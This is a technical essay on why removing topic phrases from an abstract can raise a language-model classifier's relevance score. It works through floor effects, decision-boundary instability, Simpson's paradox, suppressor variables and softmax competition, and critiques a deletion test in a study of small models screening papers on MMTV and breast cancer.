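# When deleting topic terms raises a text classifier's relevance score

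## What a deletion test measures and what result to expect

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a few categories. In literature screening, researchers sort many papers by title and abstract, usually by how relevant they are to a stated question. Language models now do some of this sorting. In a deletion test, a researcher removes a phrase from an abstract, runs the model again and compares the two outputs to find out what the model's judgement depends on. If the phrase names the topic, one would expect the relevance rating to go down.

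Deleting topic terms from a text sometimes raises a classifier's relevance score. In *Small Language Models Can Use Nuanced Reasoning For Health Science Research Classification*, Dawood, Moonsamy and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, rate abstracts by how much they help to decide whether a virus resembling the mouse mammary tumour virus (MMTV) can cause breast cancer in humans. Masking "MMTV" in one abstract lowered the rating, but masking "MMTV-like env sequences" in another, a phrase for genetic material of the suspected virus, raised it. They concluded that shallow correlations in the text drive part of the model's predictions. That may be right, but a rise alone does not establish it, because of how a language model arrives at a rating.

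### From text to score to label

There are two common ways to make a classifier out of a language model. One is fine-tuning: developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text, attach an output layer, and train it further on examples that people have labelled. The usual base for this was long an encoder such as BERT, which processes a text in both directions at once. The models behind chatbots are decoders, which work from left to right and predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), but they accept an output layer too. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, attached one to a range of decoders and wrote out the arithmetic. The model turns the text $x$ into a vector $s(x)$, and the output layer, with trained weights $W$ and $b$, turns the vector into one number per class:

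$$z = W s(x) + b$$

These numbers are the logits. They can take any value, so a further function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The class with the highest probability becomes the label. When each label is a separate yes-or-no question, the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts each logit to a probability separately, and the label applies if that probability exceeds a threshold. Yousefiramandi and Cooney set the threshold at 0.5.

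The other way is prompting, which needs no extra layer and often no labelled examples. In *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025), the simplest prompt contains the title, the abstract, the inclusion criteria and an instruction to answer "include" or "exclude". The model still uses logits and a softmax to produce that word, but over every token in its vocabulary. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, calculated a score from the probabilities of the first answer token. They added up the probabilities for the variants of "yes" and for the variants of "no", then rescaled the two sums to add up to 1. If the variants of "yes" total 0.60, those of "no" total 0.20, and other tokens share the remaining 0.20, the relevance score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Of the five ways of processing the output that they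 compared on abstracts from 15 drug reviews, this one gave the best class probabilities.

Because of the rescaling, deleting a phrase can raise the score even when "yes" becomes less probable. If the deletion shifts probability towards tokens that are neither "yes" nor "no", so that "yes" drops to 0.45 and "no" to 0.09, the score rises to 0.83.

Most experimenters never see such a score. Proboszcz and Cichosz found that the earlier studies of prompted classifiers they reviewed all used only the label, which leaves the user no threshold to adjust. But a prompted model still has an implicit threshold, which changes with the wording of the prompt. The 2024 study *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models with six prompts that favoured inclusion to different degrees, and found that the share of eligible papers the models identified varied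 significantly with the prompt. So whether a deletion changes the label depends partly on the prompt's wording.

### The deletion effect

Write $s(x)$ now for the score that the model gives the full text and $s(x \setminus t)$ for its score once the phrase $t$ is gone. The deletion effect is

$$\Delta = s(x \setminus t) - s(x)$$

and a positive value means that the score rose. The score may be a probability $p$, or it may be the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The choice matters because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, where a large change in the logits barely moves them. Log-odds undo this compression: for a classifier with a single logistic output they are simply the logit. Three invented cases show the difference.

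| Score before | Score after | Change in probability | Change in log-odds | Label at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.54 | +0.08 | +0.32 | flips to relevant |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.54 | unchanged |
| 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.12 | unchanged |

The last deletion barely changes the probability, but it triples the odds, from about 32:1 to 99:1. An experiment that records only labels would detect only the first case, even though its change in log-odds is the smallest of the three.

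Changes in log-odds can also be read as evidence. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses the weight of evidence, a statistical measure of how much a piece of evidence shifts the log-odds of a hypothesis. A positive weight supports the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is "this abstract is relevant" and the evidence is the phrase, the deletion effect in log-odds is the weight of evidence with its sign reversed. A rise after deletion therefore means that the phrase was evidence against relevance in that text.

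This holds only if the score on the altered text fairly approximates the model's odds without the phrase. Cutting a phrase can leave a broken sentence, while masking it inserts a foreign token, and the model processes that change too. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for explaining language models, that it is unclear which baseline to choose when removing a feature. Two experimenters who remove the same phrase in different ways may therefore get different effects.

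Much of the literature subtracts in the other order. *AttriBoT* (2024), which measures how much each source in a prompt contributes to a model's answer, takes the log-probability of the answer before removal minus the log-probability after it, so a positive value means the log-probability fell. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) also calculates the change in log-odds as before minus after, but for whichever class the model predicted from the full text. If that class was "irrelevant", a positive value means the relevance score rose.

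Some methods discard scores of one sign. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts AttriBoT to separate what a model takes from its prompt from what it already knew, and sets a passage's score to zero if removing the passage made the answer more probable. That may be sensible for crediting sources, but in abstract screening it would erase the cases where deleting topic terms raises the relevance score.

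A topic phrase is a word or phrase that counts towards relevance under the labelling rule, the criteria people use to decide the correct label. Inverted sensitivity is a positive deletion effect for a topic phrase whose removal should have lowered the score. This definition depends heavily on whether the score should have fallen.

### When a fall is the right expectation

The score should fall only if the labelling rule counts the deleted phrase towards relevance and the remaining text contains no substitute for it. Either condition can fail in ordinary abstracts.

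One of the drug reviews that Proboszcz and Cichosz used concerns beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. An abstract reporting a trial of atenolol might mention the drug by name six times and describe it as "a beta blocker" once. A pharmacologist would still include the paper if "beta blocker" were deleted, and so should a model with the same knowledge, which means the correct deletion effect is about zero. Models do make this kind of inference. One that Proboszcz and Cichosz tested connected an abstract with beta blockers because doctors often prescribe them for migraine, and its output noted that the abstract never mentioned them.

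Any test that removes one thing at a time can understate the importance of terms that can replace each other. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this leave-one-out approach, which measures a single deletion from the full input, from Shapley values, which average a piece's contribution over many subsets of the input. It also notes that pieces of a prompt can interact nonlinearly. If "atenolol" and "beta blocker" can each stand in for the other, deleting either one alone barely changes the score, but deleting both may lower it sharply. The two near-zero effects therefore don't prove that the model ignores the drug.

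The labelling rule can also depend on more than the topic. The experts behind the drug reviews rejected papers for reasons such as the wrong population or study design, and Proboszcz and Cichosz found that their prompts worked better when they mentioned the article's quality as well as its subject. An abstract that fails on study design is irrelevant with or without the drug's name, so its score should already be low and deleting the name can lower it only slightly. Deleting the words that reveal the unsuitable design should raise the score. In a sentence like "we excluded patients taking beta blockers", the topic's name is part of a reason to reject the paper, so a higher score after deleting it could be correct.

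Before running the test, someone has to decide the correct label for the altered abstract. If a careful reader applying the labelling rule could not determine it, neither a rise nor a fall in the score counts as an error.

### Spurious features and shortcuts

When a deletion raises a score it was expected to lower, researchers usually suspect a spurious feature, which is a property of the text that correlates with the label in some data but has no bearing on the question. For example, if most of the relevant papers in a collection came from one laboratory that often used a certain phrase, a classifier could do well by detecting that phrase.

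Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the general account of such behaviour in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort decision rules by which data they work on. Many rules do not fit the training data. Others fit it but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both kinds of data but fails on data that differ systematically from them, where the intended rule would still work.

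Their toy case is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but could only guess when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Nothing in the training data indicated which of the two its makers wanted it to learn. Similarly, in one dataset of arguments, BERT could pick the correct line of argument more often than chance by detecting the word "not".

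For a fine-tuned classifier, one can search the labelled examples for such correlations. This is harder with a prompted model, because its rule comes from both its original training and the prompt. Proboszcz and Cichosz acknowledge that nobody outside the developers knows what the training data of the models they used contained.

Shortcut learning does not by itself predict that a score will rise, though. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Erasing the cow from a picture but leaving the grass should barely change the score of a classifier that relies on grass. Likewise, a screening model that relied only on the laboratory's favourite phrase would show a deletion effect near zero for the name of the virus. For the score to rise, the topic phrase must have been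 lowering it, or the deletion must have changed something else the model responds to.

### The score rose, the model uses a spurious feature, the model misunderstands the topic

These are separate claims, and they need different evidence.

Running a model once on the original text and once on the text without its topic terms is enough to show that the score rose. Showing that the rise is larger than the change in score any deletion would cause takes more runs.

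To show that the model's decision rule relies on a spurious feature, an experimenter has to identify the feature and show that the predictions follow it when it no longer correlates with the label. Geirhos and colleagues could say that their network used location because they moved the stars and moons. Deleting a topic phrase changes a different part of the text, not the suspected feature, so the experimenter has to guess what the model was using. The score can also rise when no spurious feature is involved, as the sentence about excluded patients shows, and the grass classifier relies on a spurious feature without producing any rise.

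The claim that the model misunderstands the topic is stronger still, because it concerns an ability. Geirhos and colleagues warn against confusing performance on a dataset with the ability it is supposed to measure. They describe rats that seemed to run a maze by distinguishing subtle differences in colour but were actually smelling the paint. They conclude that researchers should not credit a machine learning model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results. A good screening score is therefore weak evidence that a model understands virology.

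A single odd deletion result is weak evidence that the model misunderstands the concept, because a model can apply the labelling rule correctly to most abstracts and rely on an accidental cue in a few. Geirhos and colleagues say that finding shortcuts does not mean neural networks cannot acquire high-level abilities. Showing a misunderstanding would require errors that recur across many abstracts and follow the concept however it is worded.

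## A case report from medical literature screening

Dawood and colleagues wanted to know whether language models small enough to run on a laptop could filter papers for an "AI co-scientist", a system that searches the scientific literature, discards most of what it finds and passes the rest to a larger model for close reading. They ran the deletion test last, to check which words the small models' labels depended on.

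Their topic is whether a virus found in human breast tumours causes breast cancer. The virus is nearly identical to MMTV, the main cause of mammary cancer in mice, but decades of studies have reached conflicting results about whether it causes the disease in humans. The team collected the titles and abstracts of 100 papers and settled each label in discussions led by a specialist in infectious diseases and oncology. They judged 38 papers relevant, 15 somewhat relevant and 47 irrelevant.

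Under their labelling rule, a paper is relevant if it gives causal evidence on whether the virus, or a member of its species or family, causes cancer of any kind in humans or animals. A theoretical model of how the virus might cause breast cancer is also relevant. A paper is somewhat relevant if it mentions both the virus and breast cancer without offering causal evidence or argument, or if it examines whether other microbes cause breast cancer and its findings could plausibly apply to the virus. Everything else is irrelevant.

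The rule therefore gives the virus more weight than the disease. A study of this virus and another cancer is relevant, while a study of an unrelated microbe and breast cancer is at best somewhat relevant. Evidence that the virus does not cause cancer counts as much as evidence that it does.

### How well the models sorted the papers

The deletion test used two models, Qwen2.5 and the slightly larger Llama 3 (8 billion parameters). Both worked zero-shot, with the rule but no labelled examples in the prompt. They had to answer with one of the three labels or "No Classification", and the temperature was zero, so they always output the most probable next token.

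On the 50 papers set aside for testing, Qwen2.5 matched the experts' judgments 76% of the time and Llama 3 70%. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 90%, but OpenAI's GPT-5 reached only 60%, apparently because it applied a strict standard for causal evidence. When the team checked only whether the models separated relevant papers from all others, Qwen2.5 was right on 90% of the papers and Llama 3 on 80%.

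Only one way of distributing the 50 papers reproduces all of Qwen2.5's published averages:

| Experts' label | Qwen2.5: relevant | Qwen2.5: somewhat relevant | Qwen2.5: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (21 papers) | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Somewhat relevant (7 papers) | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Irrelevant (22 papers) | 0 | 0 | 22 |

Qwen2.5 never rated a paper higher than the experts did, but it missed every paper they considered somewhat relevant. It used the "somewhat relevant" label only twice, both times for papers the experts considered fully relevant.

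### The deletion test

The team used spaCy, a software library that parses sentences, to find the noun phrases in each title and abstract. For each phrase, they replaced every occurrence with a placeholder and noted the model's new label. If the label changed, they considered the phrase important to the model's decision. They ran the test on the whole dataset and described three papers in detail.

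| Paper and model | Deletions reported to raise the rating | Deletions reported to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper 26, Qwen2.5 | "MMTV-like env sequences", "MMTV-like sag sequences", "human breast cells", "first primary invasive breast cancer", "countries", "it", "40 years", "testing", "control" | |
| Paper 91, Qwen2.5 | "microRNAs", "the levels" | "MMTV" |
| Paper 26, Llama 3 | "MMTV-like env sequences", "No", "specimens", "evidence" | |
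| Paper 94, Llama 3 | | "mice", "wild-type BALB/c mice", "Mtv-null animals", "susceptibility", "V. cholerae" |

Dawood and colleagues thought the fall in Paper 91's rating showed that Qwen2.5 had recognised a central concept, but they attributed the rises in Paper 26's rating to shallow correlations. They found the rises after deleting "countries" and "40 years" even more striking than the rise after deleting the name of the viral sequences. Because Llama 3 behaved similarly, they suggested that the weakness might be common to models of about this size. They advised using such models as a first filter and leaving final decisions to stronger models or to people.

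The advice is sensible, and the results support it. The explanation in terms of shallow correlations is much less secure.

### A text in the lowest class can only move up

Because the test recorded only labels, the starting label limited which changes were possible. An abstract that started as "irrelevant" could only keep that label or move to a more relevant one. This floor effect can produce convincing examples of inverted sensitivity from a model that has none.

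Take an invented abstract with 60 phrases, 12 of which name the topic. The model labels it "irrelevant", and deleting any phrase, whatever it means, has a 5% chance of changing the label. On average three deletions will change it, and all three changes will be upward. The chance that at least one of the 12 topic phrases is among them is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

In 100 such abstracts, an experimenter would find about 46 in which deleting a topic phrase raised the rating, even though the model treats topic phrases exactly like all other phrases. At the other end of the scale, the bias makes the model look better than it is. If a text is already labelled "relevant", its rating can only change by falling, so any change after deleting a topic phrase looks like the expected result.

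The floor effect does not explain why Qwen2.5's rating of Paper 26 rose, although Dawood and colleagues list it among five relevant papers that several models rated too low. Qwen2.5 labelled three relevant test papers "irrelevant" (Papers 30, 93 and 98), and Paper 26 was not one of them. It cannot have started as "relevant" either, because its rating rose. It must have started as "somewhat relevant", with room to move either way. Paper 91 moved in both directions, so it also started as "somewhat relevant".

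Llama 3, however, missed ten of the 21 relevant test papers, and its published averages imply that it put three or four of them in the lowest class. If Paper 26 was among these, Llama 3 could only have changed its label upward. That would weaken the most suggestive agreement in the study, that deleting "MMTV-like env sequences" raised the same paper's rating in two models.

### Close to a boundary, the word hardly matters

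Even without a floor, a label can be unstable. Suppose that "somewhat relevant" leads "relevant" by a margin of $m$ logits. Deleting a phrase alters the text and so shifts both logits a little, and the label rises if the shift in favour of "relevant" is larger than $m$. If these shifts average zero and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of deletions that raise the label is

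$$P(\text{rise}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.4$ and a margin of 0.8, about 2% of deletions raise the label, which is one or two phrases out of 60. With a margin of 0.1 the share is 40%, or 24 phrases. The figures are invented, but they show that the margin can matter far more than the phrase. If the boundary above is close and the one below is distant, nearly all the changes will be upward, whichever words the experimenter deletes.

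This fits what Qwen2.5 did with Paper 26. The nine deletions in the table have little in common except that each moved the result toward relevance. "It" probably comes from the abstract's phrase "it was reported", where the word refers to nothing. If the model had learned a spurious correlation, its response to particular words should be traceable to its training data, but it is hard to think of a reason why "it", "testing" and "countries" should all count against relevance. If the abstract was close to the boundary between classes, deleting a word could change the classification even if the model had not learned to associate that word with irrelevance.

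The study's accuracy figures are further evidence of instability. The team also gave Qwen2.5 essentially the same rule through DSPy, a programming framework that passes the title, the abstract and the label as separate fields. The model then recognised 11 of the 21 relevant papers (52%) instead of 16 (76%). The label therefore changed for at least five relevant papers, although their abstracts were the same. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this, because it removes only the randomness in choosing a token from a given set of probabilities.

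The classifier may be unstable on this text and also rely on a spurious feature, and the placeholder may have shifted the score in the same direction for every deletion. Dawood and colleagues took the effect of deleting unrelated words as a further sign of shallow correlations, but the same effect would be expected if the text were near the decision boundary. That effect also makes the rise after deleting "MMTV-like env sequences" less informative about the topic.

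The team proposed that when a search returns many papers, only those labelled "relevant" should go on to the larger model. Under that policy, Qwen2.5 would discard Paper 26 as written but keep it if the word "countries" were removed. This is a poor basis for deciding whether to keep a paper, so the cause may not matter much to someone using the filter.

### Whether the ratings should have fallen

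Dawood and colleagues' labelling rule does not always support their assumption that removing key topic phrases should make a paper look less relevant.

Judging by its phrases, Paper 26 reports a negative finding. Park, Southey and colleagues (2011), in *No evidence of MMTV-like env sequences in specimens*, looked for genetic material of the virus in tumours from an Australian study of breast cancer in families and found none in 42 specimens. Glenn, Salmons and colleagues (2010), in *Mouse mammary tumor-like virus and human breast cancer*, a letter published before the article, contrasted this result with positive reports from laboratories in several countries, including Australia.

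Deleting "MMTV-like env sequences" leaves much of the topic in place. The abstract still mentions MMTV-like sag sequences, another part of the viral genome. It also still discusses the disputed association between MMTV and human breast cancer and describes a search for something in breast cancer specimens. A careful reader would probably infer what was missing and still call the paper relevant, so the correct deletion effect is close to zero. There is even less reason for the score to fall when "first primary invasive breast cancer" or "human breast cells" is deleted, because evidence about this virus and any cancer counts as relevant under the rule.

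The experts had labelled Paper 26 relevant, so Qwen2.5 corrected an error when it raised its rating from "somewhat relevant" to "relevant". It may have done so for no good reason, but this is not a clear case of inverted sensitivity.

The Llama 3 results for the same paper suggest a more specific explanation. The four reported deletions that raised its rating were "No", "evidence", "MMTV-like env sequences" and "specimens", all from the opening words of the title. Removing any of them damages the statement that the researchers looked for the virus and did not find it. Dawood and colleagues suspected a bias towards positive findings from the effect of "No". In this title, "evidence" and "specimens" are also part of the negative result, although Dawood and colleagues treated them as unrelated words.

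If Llama 3 rates papers lower for reporting negative findings, it is misapplying the rule, which accepts evidence in either direction. That would be a fairly systematic error rather than random sensitivity to stray words. One title is not enough to establish this, and it would not explain Qwen2.5's response to "countries" or "40 years". Results from the larger models do not settle the question either, because the study gives incompatible accounts of how GPT-5 handled negative findings. GPT-5 correctly rated such studies relevant according to the error analysis, but only somewhat relevant according to the discussion of limitations.

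Paper 91 also appears to have a title that denies something, since its phrases match those in *MMTV does not encode viral microRNAs*. In that paper, Kincaid, Panicker and colleagues studied whether the virus produces or alters microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. Dawood and colleagues describe "microRNAs" and "the levels" as central to that investigation. "MicroRNAs" certainly is, but a term can be central to a paper without counting towards its relevance under the rule, which concerns the virus and cancer. Without the word "microRNAs", the abstract still opens by stating that MMTV induces breast cancer in mice and then describes the mechanism that researchers think is responsible, so nothing in the rule requires the rating to fall. Deleting "MMTV" is a better test because the rule depends on the identity of the virus, and Qwen2.5 responded to that deletion as expected.

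A paper can qualify as somewhat relevant just by mentioning both the virus and breast cancer, so the same words can support this middle label as well as the top one.

Every deletion reported for Paper 94 lowered its rating, so it does not show inverted sensitivity. The paper appears to be *Endogenous MMTV Proviruses Induce Susceptibility to Both Viral and Bacterial Pathogens* (Bhadra, Lozano and colleagues, 2006), which examined how copies of MMTV built into mouse DNA affect the animals' resistance to that virus and to the cholera bacterium. Dawood and colleagues called "susceptibility" and "V. cholerae" unrelated terms and objected that removing them had much the same effect as removing the references to mice. The objection is fair for "V. cholerae", since the cholera bacterium has no bearing on breast cancer, but less fair for "susceptibility", which describes what the viral copies do to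 the animals.

### Examples without rates

The study reports which deletions changed the label in a few chosen abstracts, but not how often deletions changed it overall. For Paper 26, the text lists four topical phrases and five unrelated ones whose removal raised Qwen2.5's rating. To tell whether deleting topical phrases was more likely to raise the rating, readers would also need to know how many deletions of each kind left the label unchanged.

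The nine examples don't show whether the topic mattered, because that depends on how many phrases of each kind the abstract contained. If it contained 10 topical phrases and 50 others, 40% of the topical deletions raised the rating, against 10% of the rest, and the model was responding to the topic in a strange way. If it contained 16 topical phrases and 20 others, the rate was 25% for both, and the topic made no difference. The deletions of unrelated phrases could have served as controls, but the study presents their effect as a second symptom and doesn't compare the rates.

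Knowing how often a deletion raises the rating across papers would also help to distinguish a spurious feature from an unstable label. If deleting "countries" raised the rating in most of the abstracts that contain the word, that would suggest a spurious feature. The label would more likely be unstable if the rating rose only in abstracts that were already close to a boundary, and deleting other words there had the same effect. The team ran the necessary deletions on all 100 abstracts but did not publish these rates. They list further methods as future work, including gradient-based attribution, which traces an output back to individual words through the model's internal calculations.

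### Larger models and later work

The team did not run the deletion test on the frontier models in the comparison, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90% accuracy does not show whether its ratings rise when topic terms are deleted. When the team read the model's explanations, they found that it labeled studies with nearly identical designs differently depending on whether the authors presented their work as a causal argument. A model's explanations of its own decisions are weaker evidence than changing the text and observing the result.

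Results from two small models don't show how small models behave in general. Dawood and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 may not represent others of their size, yet they suggest that the deletion results reflect a general property of such models.

Dawood and colleagues posted the study as a preprint on 6 December 2025. Several of its authors also contributed to *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which also uses this virus and breast cancer as its test case. In the 2026 paper, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models from the same companies extract and appraise the evidence in 24 papers. This close reading comes after filtering, so good results on it would not show what the filter's labels depend on.

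*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (October 2026) examines an encoder model that sorts medical abstracts by type of disease, and estimates how much each word contributed to the chosen class. The model classified one abstract, on the safety of lung biopsies in 169 outpatients, under neoplasms (tumours). The word "biopsy" alone dominated the decision, although the abstract had no cancer context. A learned shortcut is a plausible explanation, because doctors often take biopsies when they suspect cancer, and deleting the word would probably lower the neoplasm score. For another misclassified abstract, the analysis pointed to words such as "it" and "diagnose", where no similar shortcut is apparent. Qwen2.5's response to Paper 26 looks more like the second error than the first.

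## Why a topic term can count against relevance

When a text lies close to a decision boundary, deleting almost any word can raise its rating. But a score can also rise consistently when one particular topic phrase is deleted, even in a model that fits its training data as well as possible. This can happen for several reasons, only some of which involve a shortcut. The phrase may be associated with irrelevance given the rest of the text, or it may cancel noise in another feature. It may also support a different class or be negated in the text.

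### A good sign overall and a bad sign in context

Suppose reviewers have labelled 100 papers. Some contain M, the name of the virus that interests them, and some contain E, an expression typical of experiments on what causes tumours.

| Terms in the paper | Papers | Relevant | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and E | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| E only | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| M only | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Neither | 30 | 6 | 20% |

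Overall, M goes with relevance. Of the 60 papers that contain it, 32 are relevant (53%), against 15 of the 40 that lack it (37.5%). Yet M goes with irrelevance among the papers that contain E (75% against 90%) and also among those that don't (10% against 20%). Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because M and E tend to occur together: two thirds of the papers with M also contain E, but only a quarter of the papers without M do. The overall shares are averages weighted by these proportions:

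$$P(\text{relevant} \mid M) = \tfrac{2}{3}(0.75) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.10) = 0.53$$

$$P(\text{relevant} \mid \text{no } M) = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.90) + \tfrac{3}{4}(0.20) = 0.375$$

If a predictor used M alone, deleting M would lower its score from 0.53 to 0.375, as an experimenter would expect. The best predictor for this corpus uses both M and E, and its sensitivity to M is inverted, so deleting M raises its score. The score rises from 0.75 to 0.90 (1.10 in log-odds) for a text that contains E, and from 0.10 to 0.20 (0.81 in log-odds) for a text without E.

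This predictor gives the right share for every group of papers in the collection, but deleting a term can give an abstract the features of a group it does not belong to. The ten papers with E alone never contained M. Perhaps most of them use a newer name for the virus, which would explain why nearly all are relevant. Once an experimenter deletes M from one of the forty abstracts, that abstract has the same features as those ten papers, so it gets the score that is correct for them, 0.90, even though it is still one of the forty.

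Whether this is a shortcut depends on why the papers without M were relevant more often. If the reason is specific to this collection, the rule is a shortcut and will fail on papers from elsewhere. The difference could also be due to chance. If the true relevance rate for papers with E were 75%, with or without M, nine or more out of ten would still turn out relevant about 24% of the time. A model that learned the reversal from such a chance result would be overfitting.

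### A feature that cancels noise

A feature can have a large weight even if it is uncorrelated with the label. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains this with brain recordings. One channel picks up the signal of interest mixed with the heartbeat, while another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the heartbeat channel from the mixed one recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear classifier gives the mixed channel a weight of 1 and the heartbeat channel a weight of −1. The heartbeat channel is called a suppressor variable because it does not predict the label on its own but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in the other channel.

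Something similar could happen in a collection that reviewers built by searching for a virus's name. Every abstract then contains the name, and the number of times it appears might be unrelated to relevance. Suppose words such as "cause" and "induce" are more common in relevant papers, but also in any paper that discusses the virus at length. A classifier would then do better by discounting some of the causal language in abstracts that repeat the name often.

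Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the weight for a model with two features. In the screening example, let $z$ be +1 for relevant papers and −1 for irrelevant ones, with both equally common. Let $x_1$ be the frequency of causal words and $x_2$ the frequency of the virus's name, each measured from its average:

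$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ follow a normal distribution with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. In this setting the best weights are proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance matrix times the difference between the class averages, which is zero for $x_2$:

$$w \propto \begin{pmatrix} s_1^2 & c s_1 s_2 \\ c s_1 s_2 & s_2^2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -c\, s_1/s_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

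If the noise in the two features is positively correlated, the name gets a negative weight. The log-odds of relevance are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{2}{s_1^2(1-c^2)}\left(x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2\right)$$

Suppose $s_1 = s_2 = 1$, $c = 0.5$, and both frequencies in an abstract are one unit above average. The abstract's log-odds of relevance are then 1.33, a probability of 0.79. Deleting enough mentions of the name to bring its frequency down to the average doubles the log-odds to 2.67 and raises the probability to 0.94.

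With these values, the negative weight on the name raises accuracy from 84% with causal words alone to 88%. But the gain depends on the correlation in the noise. In a new collection where $c$ is zero, the same weights give 81%, so the classifier would do better without the name. Relying on the name is fragile in much the same way as relying on a shortcut, though the name is not a spurious feature in the usual sense, because it was never associated with the label.

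Suppression can also make the score fall when a phrase is deleted, as an experimenter would expect. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the best classifier gives the uninformative channel a positive weight twice that of the informative one. This raises the correlation between the output and the true class from 0.83 to 0.92, although the uninformative channel's own correlation with the class is 0.04. So a fall in the score does not prove that the deleted phrase itself carried information about relevance.

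Removal-based importance measures do not solve the problem. Wilming and colleagues showed that dropping the suppressor from their model increases the squared error by an amount proportional to $c^2 s_1^2$, so such a measure ranks it as important whenever the noise is correlated. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same failure in simulations with a wide range of explanation methods, but described the effect on real applications as hard to estimate. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that suppressors often aren't the features an expert expects to matter. A virologist who saw a negative weight on the virus's name might conclude that the model had learned the topic wrongly, when the weight was only correcting another count.

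### The asthma weight

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-documented example of a weight with an unexpected sign. In the 1990s, a research project tried several machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. A rule-based system trained on patient records learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

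The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without it, they would have been at much higher risk. Logistic regression learned the same pattern. The neural networks were more accurate than either, but the researchers decided against using them on patients because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

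Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a model that adds up separate, visible contributions to the log-odds from each feature and a few pairs of features. It predicted deaths slightly better than logistic regression did, but it too lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, where they suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. They could repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

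Deleting asthma from a patient's record would therefore raise the predicted risk of death. This is the numerical counterpart of inverted sensitivity, but asthma was not a suppressor variable, because it was correlated with survival in the data. The reversal came from the labels, which recorded who died after treatment, while the doctors needed to know who would die without it. A screening project could create the same problem by sending all papers that name the virus to a strict reviewer and all others to a lenient one. The virus's name would then be correlated with rejection, and a model that predicted the labels well would count it against relevance.

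In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model correct for insurers but not for decisions about treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, and the asthma weight has the right sign for that.

### Support for a rival class

All these weights come from fitting a model to labelled data. Qwen2.5 received no labelled abstracts in the medical screening study, so any such weight must have come from its earlier training, not from the labels of those 100 papers. Competition between classes can raise a score without any such weight, because the softmax makes each class's probability depend on all the logits.

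Here is an invented example with three classes, like those in the medical study:

| | Relevant | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the phrase | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Logit without the phrase | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Probability with the phrase | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Probability without the phrase | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Deleting the phrase lowers the logit for "relevant" by 0.5, but it lowers the logit for "somewhat relevant" by 1.5. The probability of "relevant" therefore rises from 0.42 to 0.60, and the label moves up a class. In general, the log-odds of class $c$ are

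$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

and they rise whenever the term for the rival classes falls by more than $z_c$ does. In the example the rivals' term falls by 1.20, from 2.31 to 1.10, which gives a deletion effect of +0.70.

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the fall of a single logit means little by itself. Adding 0.7 to all three logits in the second row would leave every probability unchanged, but the logit for "relevant" would then be 2.2 and would seem to have risen after the deletion. The gap between "relevant" and "irrelevant" shrinks from 2.0 to 1.5 after the deletion, so the phrase supported relevance over irrelevance. But "relevant" goes from 0.2 behind "somewhat relevant" to 0.8 ahead of it, so the phrase supported "somewhat relevant" even more.

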